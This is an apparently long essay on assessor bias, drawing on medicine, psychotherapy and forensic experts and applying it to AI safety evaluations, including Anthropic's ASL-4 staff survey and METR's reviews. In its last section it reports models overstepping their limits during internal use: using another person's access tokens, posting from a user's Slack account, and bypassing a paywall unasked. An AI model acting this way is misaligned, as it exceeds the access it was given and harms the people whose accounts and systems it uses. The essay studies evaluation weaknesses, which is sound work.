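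Hróbjartsson was also senior author on MetaBLIND, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. He and his colleagues write that the result surprised them, because they had expected any distortion to make blinding look more important than it is, since trials with blinded assessors also tended to be better in other respects. They couldn't tell whether blinding matters less than they had thought or whether their method was too crude to detect its effect.

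The method has weaknesses that could hide a real bias. Unblinded trials may be closer to everyday practice, with a wider range of patients who take their medicine less reliably, and so may find smaller benefits. A lenient assessor could then raise the result to match the blinded trials. MetaBLIND also had to leave out any medical question on which every trial used blinding, and those may be the questions most prone to bias, since researchers may be most careful to blind where they expect the most of it.

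The numbers conflict less than they seem to. An exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit within the intervals of both MetaBLIND and the 2012 review. The two methods also answer somewhat different questions. The trials with two assessors show that knowing the treatment can change the verdict on the same patient. MetaBLIND suggests that this does not distort the average unblinded trial very much, perhaps because many assessors have no strong expectations.

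Later syntheses of such studies favour the trials with two assessors. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, combined 41 studies, put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93), and rated this finding as high-certainty. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty as only moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between them. Both syntheses reuse existing studies, so they add little new evidence.

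Most of this research concerns benefits, whereas safety testing is more like the search for side effects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, compared trials of the same medicines at the same doses. Whether the assessors were blinded made no difference to the harms found (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07, from 858 trials). But the odds ratio for harm was 32% lower in trials where the patients knew what they were taking, and also 32% lower where the doctors and nurses treating them knew. These two results come from only about 80 trials each, probably many of the same ones, and the comparison is between trials, as in MetaBLIND. The gap was about as large for objective harms as for subjective ones, so lenient judgement can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps assessors hear of a side effect only after a patient or nurse has mentioned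 it. If so, blinding the people who grade an AI model's reported failures would do little good while the people who report them know the model and like it.

### Local doctors and central reviewers in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have compared assessors who know the treatment with assessors who don't more often than anyone else has. In many cancer trials, patients and their doctors know which drug each patient is getting. The local doctors read their patients' scans, and a central panel of radiologists who don't know the treatment reads them again. Both look for response, meaning the tumours have shrunk by a set amount, and progression, meaning the cancer has grown or spread.

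The differences in the estimated benefit are small. Local and central estimates of how well a drug delayed progression were almost identical in one analysis of 27 late-stage trials, promoted by several drug companies, with a correlation of 0.947. Funada, Luo and colleagues looked only at unblinded trials in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (2023), and found that local doctors exaggerated the delay by 5% (2% to 9%) but did not exaggerate the effect on response. However, only 62% of the reports that used both local and central assessors for progression gave both results, and only 54% did for response. Funada's team suspects that sponsors are reluctant to publish results on which the assessors disagree. If so, the true bias is larger.

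*Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) found that local doctors reported response rates that were on average 20% higher than those of central panels in late-stage trials and 24% higher in mid-stage trials. The late-stage trials had comparison groups, and the doctors overestimated responses in those groups too, so the estimated advantage of the new drug hardly changed. Most of the mid-stage trials gave every patient the drug under test, so they had no comparison group to offset the overestimate.

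Suppose the panel counts responses in 30% of patients on a new drug and 20% on an old one, while the local doctors count 36% and 24%. Both would report that the new drug produces one and a half times as many responses. But if a regulator required a response rate of at least 35%, the new drug would pass on the doctors' count and fail on the panel's. The doctors' higher counts can also make a new drug's advantage look smaller. In a trial of avelumab for urinary tract cancer, local doctors counted 43 responses with the drug and 12 without it, while the panel counted 34 and 5. The drug therefore produced about three and a half times as many responses as no drug on the doctors' count, and almost seven times as many on the panel's.

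AI developers compare models both with each other and against danger thresholds. OpenAI compared Astra's misbehaviour flags with its predecessor's, and any leniency that applied equally to both models would not have changed the ratio. But when a developer asks whether one model stays below a danger threshold, all of the graders' leniency biases the answer. Many of the most important safety judgements are of this second kind, so the reassuring results from controlled cancer trials don't apply to them.

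### What makes a judgement vulnerable

There are good reasons to expect more bias when an outcome takes more judgement, but the data are not strong. Knowing which drug a patient took is unlikely to affect anyone's judgement of whether the patient is dead. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. The pattern was similar for rating scales, but chance could explain it in both reviews, and MetaBLIND found no such pattern. Experts also disagree about which outcomes are subjective. Dello Russo and Navarra suspect that response is harder to judge than progression, while Funada's team thinks the opposite.

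Graders can agree well with one another and still share a bias. The most biased trial in the review of rating scales used a scale on which assessors normally agree very well.

Expectation also matters, as the pill and the drip suggest, but its effect is hard to measure. Hróbjartsson's team rated how deeply each unblinded assessor was involved in the trial, as a proxy for wanting the treatment to succeed, and found no link between involvement and the size of the bias. With only 21 trials, they could easily have missed one. They still expect assessors with strong leanings to be considerably more biased than the average, which includes neutral assessors.

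A blinded central panel can introduce a less obvious bias because the scans it receives depend on the local doctor's decisions. When the doctor decides that a cancer has progressed, the scans generally stop. If the panel disagrees, it has no later scans to review, and the patient drops out of its analysis at that point. When the doctor sees no progression, the scans continue and the panel can still overrule the doctor. The patients who drop out are likely to be close to getting worse, so those who remain look healthier than the whole group would. The panel's result can therefore be wrong even if its radiologists read every scan correctly. *Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)* examines this problem through simulations and three trials in ovarian cancer.

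A committee that re-examines only the cases somebody else has reported can remove false alarms but can't find missed cases. Hróbjartsson's team left such trials out of the 2012 review partly for this reason. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI transcripts contain deception. A grader catches 14 of them and wrongly flags six innocent ones, so the total of 20 is right by chance. A flawless second reviewer who sees only the flagged transcripts will remove the six false alarms and report 14. The second review makes the remaining flags more reliable but the total less accurate. A company that asks its staff to reconsider only their alarming answers has the same problem.

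### AI tests, from least to most judgement

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of these medical studies across the main types of AI test, so any ranking of those tests by their room for bias is an inference from medicine. Automatically scored tasks probably leave the least room, because whether a program passes a set of checks or a multiple-choice answer matches the key doesn't depend on who is judging. Staff still decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and whether to rerun a test that crashed. They may also look for cheating when a score is alarmingly high but accept a low score without checking it. These decisions matter most near a threshold, where discarding a run or two can change the conclusion.

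In the next kind of test, a person or another model marks answers against written criteria, such as whether the tested model refused a request or whether a set of instructions includes all the necessary steps. Most cases are clear, but the grader has some discretion when a model refuses and then gives half the answer anyway, or when a step is present but vague. A doctor judging whether a wound has healed has roughly the same discretion.

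Judging whether an answer would help an attacker takes much more imagination. The grader has to picture a particular person, guess what that person already knows, and decide how much a search engine would have supplied. The three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 so differently were answering this sort of question. An unblinded grader could err in either direction, because the same answer can reasonably be called textbook material by someone who expects the model to be harmless, or a saving of weeks of work for an attacker by someone who expects it to be dangerous.

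Grading a transcript for deception is at least as open to bias, because it usually requires a view about why the model did something. The record shows that Mythos 5.1 supplied a quotation its user had never written, but a grader has to interpret whether the model was trying to mislead anyone or had garbled an earlier message. A grader who has found the model honest for months will readily think of an innocent explanation. Deception is also rare in most tests, so a few verdicts can decide the result. If a company would hold back a model that deceives in more than 1% of 1,000 transcripts, and 12 are deceptive, a grader who reads three of those as honest mistakes brings the count down to nine, which is below the limit, despite judging 99.7% of the transcripts correctly.

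When an AI model grades such a test, the score is produced automatically but still depends just as much on judgement. Mythos 5.1 was lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, which shows that a model can have the same weakness as an unblinded neurologist. It is easy to remove the name from a transcript, but hiding the model's identity is nearly impossible for the broadest judgements, such as whether a model could replace the company's own researchers, because the people who answer have spent weeks working with it and know which model they are judging.

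## Does believing in a product bias a researcher who has no money at stake?

Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this question for half a century, because their trials cannot be double-blind, which is the usual protection against the effects of belief. Therapists have to know which therapy they are delivering. The researchers in charge have also often invented the method or practise it themselves. In 1975 the psychologist Lester Luborsky suggested that researchers who believe in one therapy could distort a comparison without meaning to. He called this belief the researcher's allegiance.

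Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. Three measures of allegiance together explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. If that were right, someone who knew only which treatments the researchers preferred could predict most of the results. The figure is probably too high, because a statistical model with three measures and only 29 studies can fit some of the noise as well as the pattern. Two of the measures were also ratings by the researchers themselves and by their colleagues, who may have known the studies' results.

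A much larger synthesis, Munder, Brütsch and colleagues' *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (2013), found a weaker link. It combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and results, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Allegiance would explain about 7% of the variance, a tenth of Luborsky's figure. If you divided the trials into two equal groups by how strongly the researchers favoured a therapy, a correlation of this size would mean that about 58% of the trials in the more favourable group had above-average results for that therapy, compared with 42% in the other group.

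Munder and colleagues also found that the size of the link depended on whether the reviewers believed in allegiance bias. Those who believed in it were more likely to find it, according to *allegiance effects* (2016), a blog post on the paper. Perhaps their belief biased their reviews, or perhaps they believed in the bias because they had seen good evidence of it. Either explanation could also account for the link in the therapy trials.

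### Inferring what a researcher believes

Researchers seldom declare their preferences. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, cite a count in which 793 of 1,198 trials showed signs of allegiance and only 25 disclosed it. Reviewers therefore have to find it themselves. They can ask the researchers or their colleagues, read the researchers' earlier publications, or look for clues in the trial report, such as an author who developed the therapy or an introduction that argues for it. Most recent reviews rely on the trial report, partly because researchers may not recognise their own bias or may not want to admit it.

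A report's warm description of a therapy may be a consequence of the therapy's success, since researchers usually finish the introduction after they have seen the results. Having developed the therapy is a safer clue to belief because it comes before the trial, but developers also know their method unusually well and can gain income and reputation if it succeeds. So although most of the psychotherapy researchers had no drug company behind them, they may still have had something to gain. It is somewhat reassuring that Munder and colleagues found a similar link however the reviewers had measured allegiance.

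The kind of involvement a researcher has with a therapy seems to matter a lot. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, studied 240 trials that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. Two of the researchers rated allegiance without looking at the results. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large when the trial's authors had an allegiance to it (interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 times as large when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists (1.15 to 4.99), though only six of the 30 meta-analyses contributed to that estimate. Across all trials by a therapy's developers, the advantage was smaller but still clear (1.36, interval 1.07 to 1.72). Trials with lesser ties, such as only training or supervising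 the therapists, showed no clear advantage.

Dragioti's team also separated trials in which somebody checked that the therapists delivered the therapy properly. Allegiance made no difference in those trials (ratio 0.99, interval 0.62 to 1.56), whereas in the unchecked trials the ratio was 1.54 (1.01 to 2.35). This fits Eisner's high-fidelity view that developers get better results because they deliver their own programme well. But the two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

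### Do researchers prefer a therapy because it works?

Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis make the main objection in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research: Separating Association From Bias* (2009). A psychologist who has read a dozen trials in which one therapy beat another will reasonably prefer the winner. If the same therapy then wins in her own trial, her result will match her preference even though the preference didn't affect it, so adjusting the result for allegiance would make it less accurate.

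If the objection fully explained the link, careful trials should show it as clearly as careless ones, because a better therapy is better in both. A meta-analysis by Munder's group, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and found a stronger link where the methods were poor. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* suggests that this may happen because enthusiasm for one therapy leaves the therapists who deliver the other less committed to it or less well prepared. However, Dragioti and colleagues found no significant relation between a trial's overall quality and the effect of allegiance.

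In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012), Munder's group also compared PTSD treatments that all focus on the traumatic memory and are unlikely to differ much in how well they work. Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in results. Because the treatments probably differ so little, that is hard to explain by researchers correctly judging which one works better.

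A more direct test compares trials run by rival camps. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, found 19 pairs of trials in which researchers with opposite preferences had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder. If one therapy is better, both camps should find that it is. If each camp finds its own therapy better, or one does and the other reports a tie, bias is a likely explanation. Ten of the 19 pairs showed one of these two patterns. Zimmerman (2021) rated seven pairs as strong matches in *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?*, the dissertation behind the paper, and five of those seven showed one of the patterns. A minority of the 19 pairs looked more like a real difference between the therapies.

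Luck can produce the suspicious pattern too. Suppose belief has no influence, and both trials in a pair have the same chances of favouring the first therapy, the second or neither. Then, whatever those chances are, at most a third of pairs will show the pattern on average, or about six of the 19. Even at that rate, ten or more pairs would show it only about 6% of the time. The result suggests bias, but 19 pairs are too few to be sure.

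Researchers with rival allegiances have also run a trial together. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, compared interpersonal therapy, guided self-help and a weight-loss programme for people with binge eating disorder. The treatments' relative results did not differ between the investigators' sites, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that allegiance bias doesn't have to occur in a well-controlled trial. A shared protocol, with rivals watching, may have suppressed the bias, or these investigators may never have been biased. One trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and a test for differences between sites can easily miss a modest one.

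Work since 2020 has found a link between researchers' allegiance and their results in some therapies but not in others. Maddox and Berle describe a 2020 reanalysis of mindfulness treatments, which had seemed to outperform other established therapies but did not in trials where the researchers had no allegiance or a balanced one. Maddox and Berle's own review covered 20 trials of a single PTSD therapy. They found no association in the 17 trials that compared it with an active alternative, but the researchers showed little allegiance, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) expected that researchers' preferences had held back humanistic therapies, but found no clear evidence of this in 50 studies (*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*). Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper (2026) found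 that allegiance mattered in trials of systemic therapy, a form of family therapy, for children and adolescents.

### Experts assigned to a side at random

None of these studies controlled what the researchers believed. A similar problem arises in court, where experts hired by the prosecution tend to rate sex offenders as more dangerous than experts hired by the defence do, but lawyers choose experts who they expect will agree with them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues ran an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts.

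Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two standard tools for assessing offenders if they agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for pay. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned. Each met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a random half that they were working for the prosecution and the other half that they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that there was no legal case, and that only four of the experts guessed this. All the experts scored the same files, which came from real past cases.

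One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist, which is scored from 0 to 40, with 30 or more usually a sign of danger. In each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were neutral.

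The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement should have produced such a gap in fewer than 3%. Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not predict the differences. When Murrie asked the experts who was most vulnerable to this bias, they tended to name people unlike themselves, with older experts naming younger ones and public employees naming private practitioners.

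The other tool, the Static-99, requires less interpretation, and the effect on it was smaller. This is better evidence than the blinding studies that judgement leaves room for bias, because the same people scored the same cases with both tools. Evaluators also have to interpret a score after calculating it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators in which the two sides differed in a similar way in how they presented scores, for example in which group of past offenders they used for comparison. Lawyers had chosen those evaluators, so the survey can't show that working for one side caused the difference.

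Murrie's experiment shows that assigning experts to a side is enough to bias their judgement, even if they had no earlier preference, but it doesn't show that belief alone is enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the experts received $400, that the lawyer's briefing was slightly slanted, and that he hinted at more paid work. Both groups got the same money, so the fee can't explain the difference between them, but a wish to please a possible future client could. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it doesn't show how far each side moved from the score an unattached expert would have given. The difference is an average, and Murrie noted that some of the experts showed no bias.

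The forensic experts' relationship with their employer involved only 15 minutes and $400, while an AI company's staff have a much longer one. That could make the staff's bias stronger. It could also make them more careful, because they have to live with the consequences of a bad release, whereas the forensic experts expected only to score a few files.

### What AI staff are attached to

Some attachment comes from using the product. The closest measured parallel may be research on psychedelic drugs, where many scientists have taken what they study. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* (Jylkkä and Mustamo, 2025) surveyed 111 academics in the field, 85% of whom had used classic psychedelics such as LSD. Those with more experience of the drugs had higher opinions of their power to improve people's wellbeing and change society. Two thirds said their own experiences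 had helped their research, but 82% saw a substantial risk that such experiences bias results.

Most respondents (72%) also said their experiences had sparked their interest in the field. Enthusiasts had therefore selected themselves into the research, as they probably do at AI companies, where people who find the models useless or alarming are less likely to apply. The survey measured opinions rather than findings, and people willing to talk about their drug use may have been more likely to answer it. Leykin and DeRubeis's objection also applies here. An engineer may trust a model because it has been trustworthy, in which case her opinion is evidence about the model.

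A company's mission can create a stronger attachment than its product does. Lykos Therapeutics, which sought approval for therapy assisted by the drug MDMA, grew out of a psychedelic research association, and executives of both took part in the trials. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy*, a critical commentary, grants that drug companies are usually just as involved in their own trials, but argues that strong personal enthusiasm adds to the problem already created by the ordinary interest in profit. AI companies also recruit people who believe in a cause. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its competitors can sincerely believe that a delay would do harm by letting less careful companies get ahead. She then has an unselfish reason to read a borderline result as a pass, and she would still have it if she sold her shares.

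Safety researchers may be biased in the opposite direction, toward finding danger. Someone who joined a company because she thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will be quick to see scheming in a transcript where a product engineer would see confusion. Her career may also depend on such findings, since a paper showing that a model deceives its users attracts more attention than one that finds no deception. If she designs the test, she may choose scenarios so contrived that almost any model would misbehave.

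These two biases won't cancel out just because one company employs both kinds of people. If product engineers supply most of the impressions from daily use while safety researchers design the tests for deception, daily use will make the model look too good and the tests will make it look too bad. A release decision that rests mainly on daily use will then be too optimistic, however worried the safety team is. False alarms are also easier to correct, because colleagues can check them against the record, whereas they have nothing to check when an admirer of the model overlooks a flaw. Even so, a false alarm about a model's motives may survive the check.

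Roles within a company may matter as much as convictions. The team that criticised Anthropic's capabilities report on Opus 4.6 had the job of finding weaknesses in it. Forensic experts in Murrie's experiment shifted their scores after a short briefing, so people whose job is to object will probably find more to object to. But they still share an employer with the people they criticise, and the experiment doesn't show which loyalty would be stronger. Nobody seems to have run a version with AI evaluators, although it would be cheap. Researchers could give two groups the same transcripts, and tell one group that the transcripts came from their own company's model and the other that they came from a competitor's.

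## What are employees' own impressions of a model worth as safety evidence?

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, it would need a stricter tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). Most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. In one, where a model has to make a piece of code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. It used a new scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), and its speed-up with the standard scaffold was less than half as large. Better scaffolds might therefore bring out other abilities that the tests had missed.

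Anthropic's February risk report said that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed improved scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. In their experience, it struggled to manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, to weigh the organisation's priorities and to change course when it learned something new. But the median respondent estimated that it had doubled their productivity, with estimates of the increase ranging from 30% to 700%.

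The company acknowledged that this evidence was weak. It called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it expected near-future models to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing safeguards, but reacted to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". He thought that Anthropic's system for such decisions had broken down, and that every other company's was worse.

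### How the survey leaned

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest criticism of the survey. Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and summaries of its later conversations with respondents for the review.

METR's most damaging criticism is that the lowest available answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, Anthropic could still have reported accurately that none of them believed the model would meet the threshold, even though 30% is much higher than the "very low" risk the company was trying to establish. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

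The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line described it as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR didn't object to telling staff what the survey was for, but thought this wording could lead them to understate the model's abilities. It rated the problem as minor. Murrie's forensic experts shifted their scores after a short briefing, so even a small hint may affect staff's answers.

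Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After this follow-up, four put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The published summary counted this missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate version, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

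It was reasonable to check whether people had understood a complicated question, but Anthropic queried only the answers that implied more risk. It could therefore remove false alarms but could not find anyone who had given the reassuring answer by mistake.

METR had no reason to think the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It still thought people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form.

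The risk report also made the survey results look stronger by leaving out the word "modest". The survey had asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffold. An employee could consistently believe that modest improvements would not be enough but ambitious ones would. After the 427-fold result, that was a real possibility.

Even a perfectly worded survey might have asked about the wrong thing because, as METR pointed out, AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing researchers. Progress could become dangerously fast if models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. An employee could see this coming and still truthfully answer that the model could not replace a junior colleague.

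METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research in any dangerous field. In the summary it published in May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic did not have those months of public use to draw on when it released the model.

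### Do people know how much AI helps them?

METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work, because it had measured how wrong such judgements can be. In a 2025 trial, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

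The slowdown finding is out of date, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, perhaps by much more than it estimated. Some developers and tasks never entered the experiment, and those who gained most from AI had the most reason to avoid a trial that sometimes forbade it. A trial that can't recruit enthusiasts will underestimate the benefit, and a survey answered mostly by enthusiasts will have the opposite bias.

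Later self-reports are higher, and they are hard to check. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group it examined. METR thinks this is probably because they remembered the gap between perceived and actual speed. If so, people can correct for that gap once they know about it, though METR's staff may also do work that gains less from AI. A preliminary look at respondents' publications suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

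Anthropic's figures show how unstable such averages are. According to a comment quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median factor of 2 and a mean above 3 for the model before Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, the median was still 2, but the mean was about 2.5. This drop is more likely to come from surveying different people, and from a few extreme answers swinging a small sample, than from the better model helping less. If all 16 employees gave an estimate for Opus 4.6, a single answer of 700% would account for 44 of the 152 percentage points in the mean gain.

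By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the reported gain had reached a factor of four. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for technical staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who reports "4x" may be thinking only of the hours spent coding, or of the best day of the month.

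Counting output doesn't rely on employees' perceptions, but it has other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the gain would be if each line of code were as good and as concise as before. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried gave a gain for researchers of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness, because an AI model that writes three lines where a person would write one triples the count without adding anything.

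### Twice as fast or twelve times as fast

Under Anthropic's revised policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if AI makes the company's overall progress twice as fast. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also disclosed that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

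METR also read the private version, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how it differs. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both estimates are uncertain, so the dispute is less about the number than about how to describe a value so close to two.

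A small METR team then made its own estimate. It studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

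Readers can check the part that comes from an index combining many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Most of the benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the gains may not carry over to messier work. Some news coverage left out this qualification, including AP (2026), which reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

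METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Each of them sees only one part of the company, so their impressions are poor evidence about what drives the company as a whole.

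Staff gave a far higher figure for their own work in informal emoji polls on Slack, estimating in October that the most capable internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who like the model may have been more likely to vote, and nobody timed the work to check their answers.

The polls and METR's estimate are compatible. The polls were about how much faster people do their own tasks, whereas METR estimated how much faster the company's models improve. For example, a project might take 100 days, with 50 spent on a researcher's own work and 50 on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the 50 days of work shrink to about four, and the project takes about 54 days, which is 1.85 times as fast. Even if the researcher's work took no time, the training runs would still take 50 days, so the project could be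 at most twice as fast.

Employees were also presumably comparing their work to having no AI at all, while METR's baseline was a period in which they already had some. And AI changes which tasks people do. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more ideas. Doing such an experiment in an hour feels like an enormous gain, even though people hadn't thought it was worth a day of work.

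Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that doubling progress could nevertheless require something like a twelvefold gain for researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She starts from the fact that models improve through both greater training compute and better methods. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, the total is two. To double the total to four while compute keeps adding one, methods have to add three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

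Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes, she gets a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. That is close to the 12 from the polls.

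The match supports the polls less than it appears to. In the simplest version of the same model, with compute and methods contributing equally and AI responsible for all the acceleration, METR's lower figure of 1.3 would require only about 2.6 times the labour, and its upper figure of 3 would require 25 times, so a poll result of five or 20 would also have fitted. Twelvefold gains at individual tasks are possible, but neither the polls nor the benchmarks establish them.

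METR's conclusion has one advantage over the staff's impressions, which is that it went against the expectations of the team that reached it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. Cotra reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In the filing for its stock market launch, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

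### What daily work turns up

Employees are much better at discovering problems than at estimating quantities. When Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before its release, the model sometimes looked for login credentials that nobody had given it. In one case described in its system card, it could not log in to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used an access token that it recognized as somebody else's. In another, after a search tool failed, it found a Slack token and posted in a public channel from its user's account. Bot Mutiny describes a later case from an internal statistics project, in which Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked, to obtain aggregate vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic said that the model had not reached individual voters' records.

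Employees' ordinary work puts a model in situations that test writers might not think of in advance. A real computer contains forgotten access tokens, broken tools and colleagues' half-finished work, and an employee with a deadline gives the model a reason to get around an obstacle. Ordinary work is a good source of new tests because test writers can add such details once somebody has seen them matter.

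The volume of employees' use also helps. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions. A test of 4,100 sessions, about the size of Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, would have only a 34% chance of containing at least one case, while 100,000 sessions of ordinary work would contain about ten. An audit makes up some of the difference by concentrating on situations likely to provoke bad behaviour.

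Some weaknesses take days to appear. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will complete a ten-step test without an error about 90% of the time, but a 200-step project only 13% of the time. An engineer who builds on the model's work may discover an error weeks later, when something else breaks. A short test ends when it is scored, so it can miss such errors. The failings that staff reported in Opus 4.6, such as losing track of a large codebase, also take time to appear.

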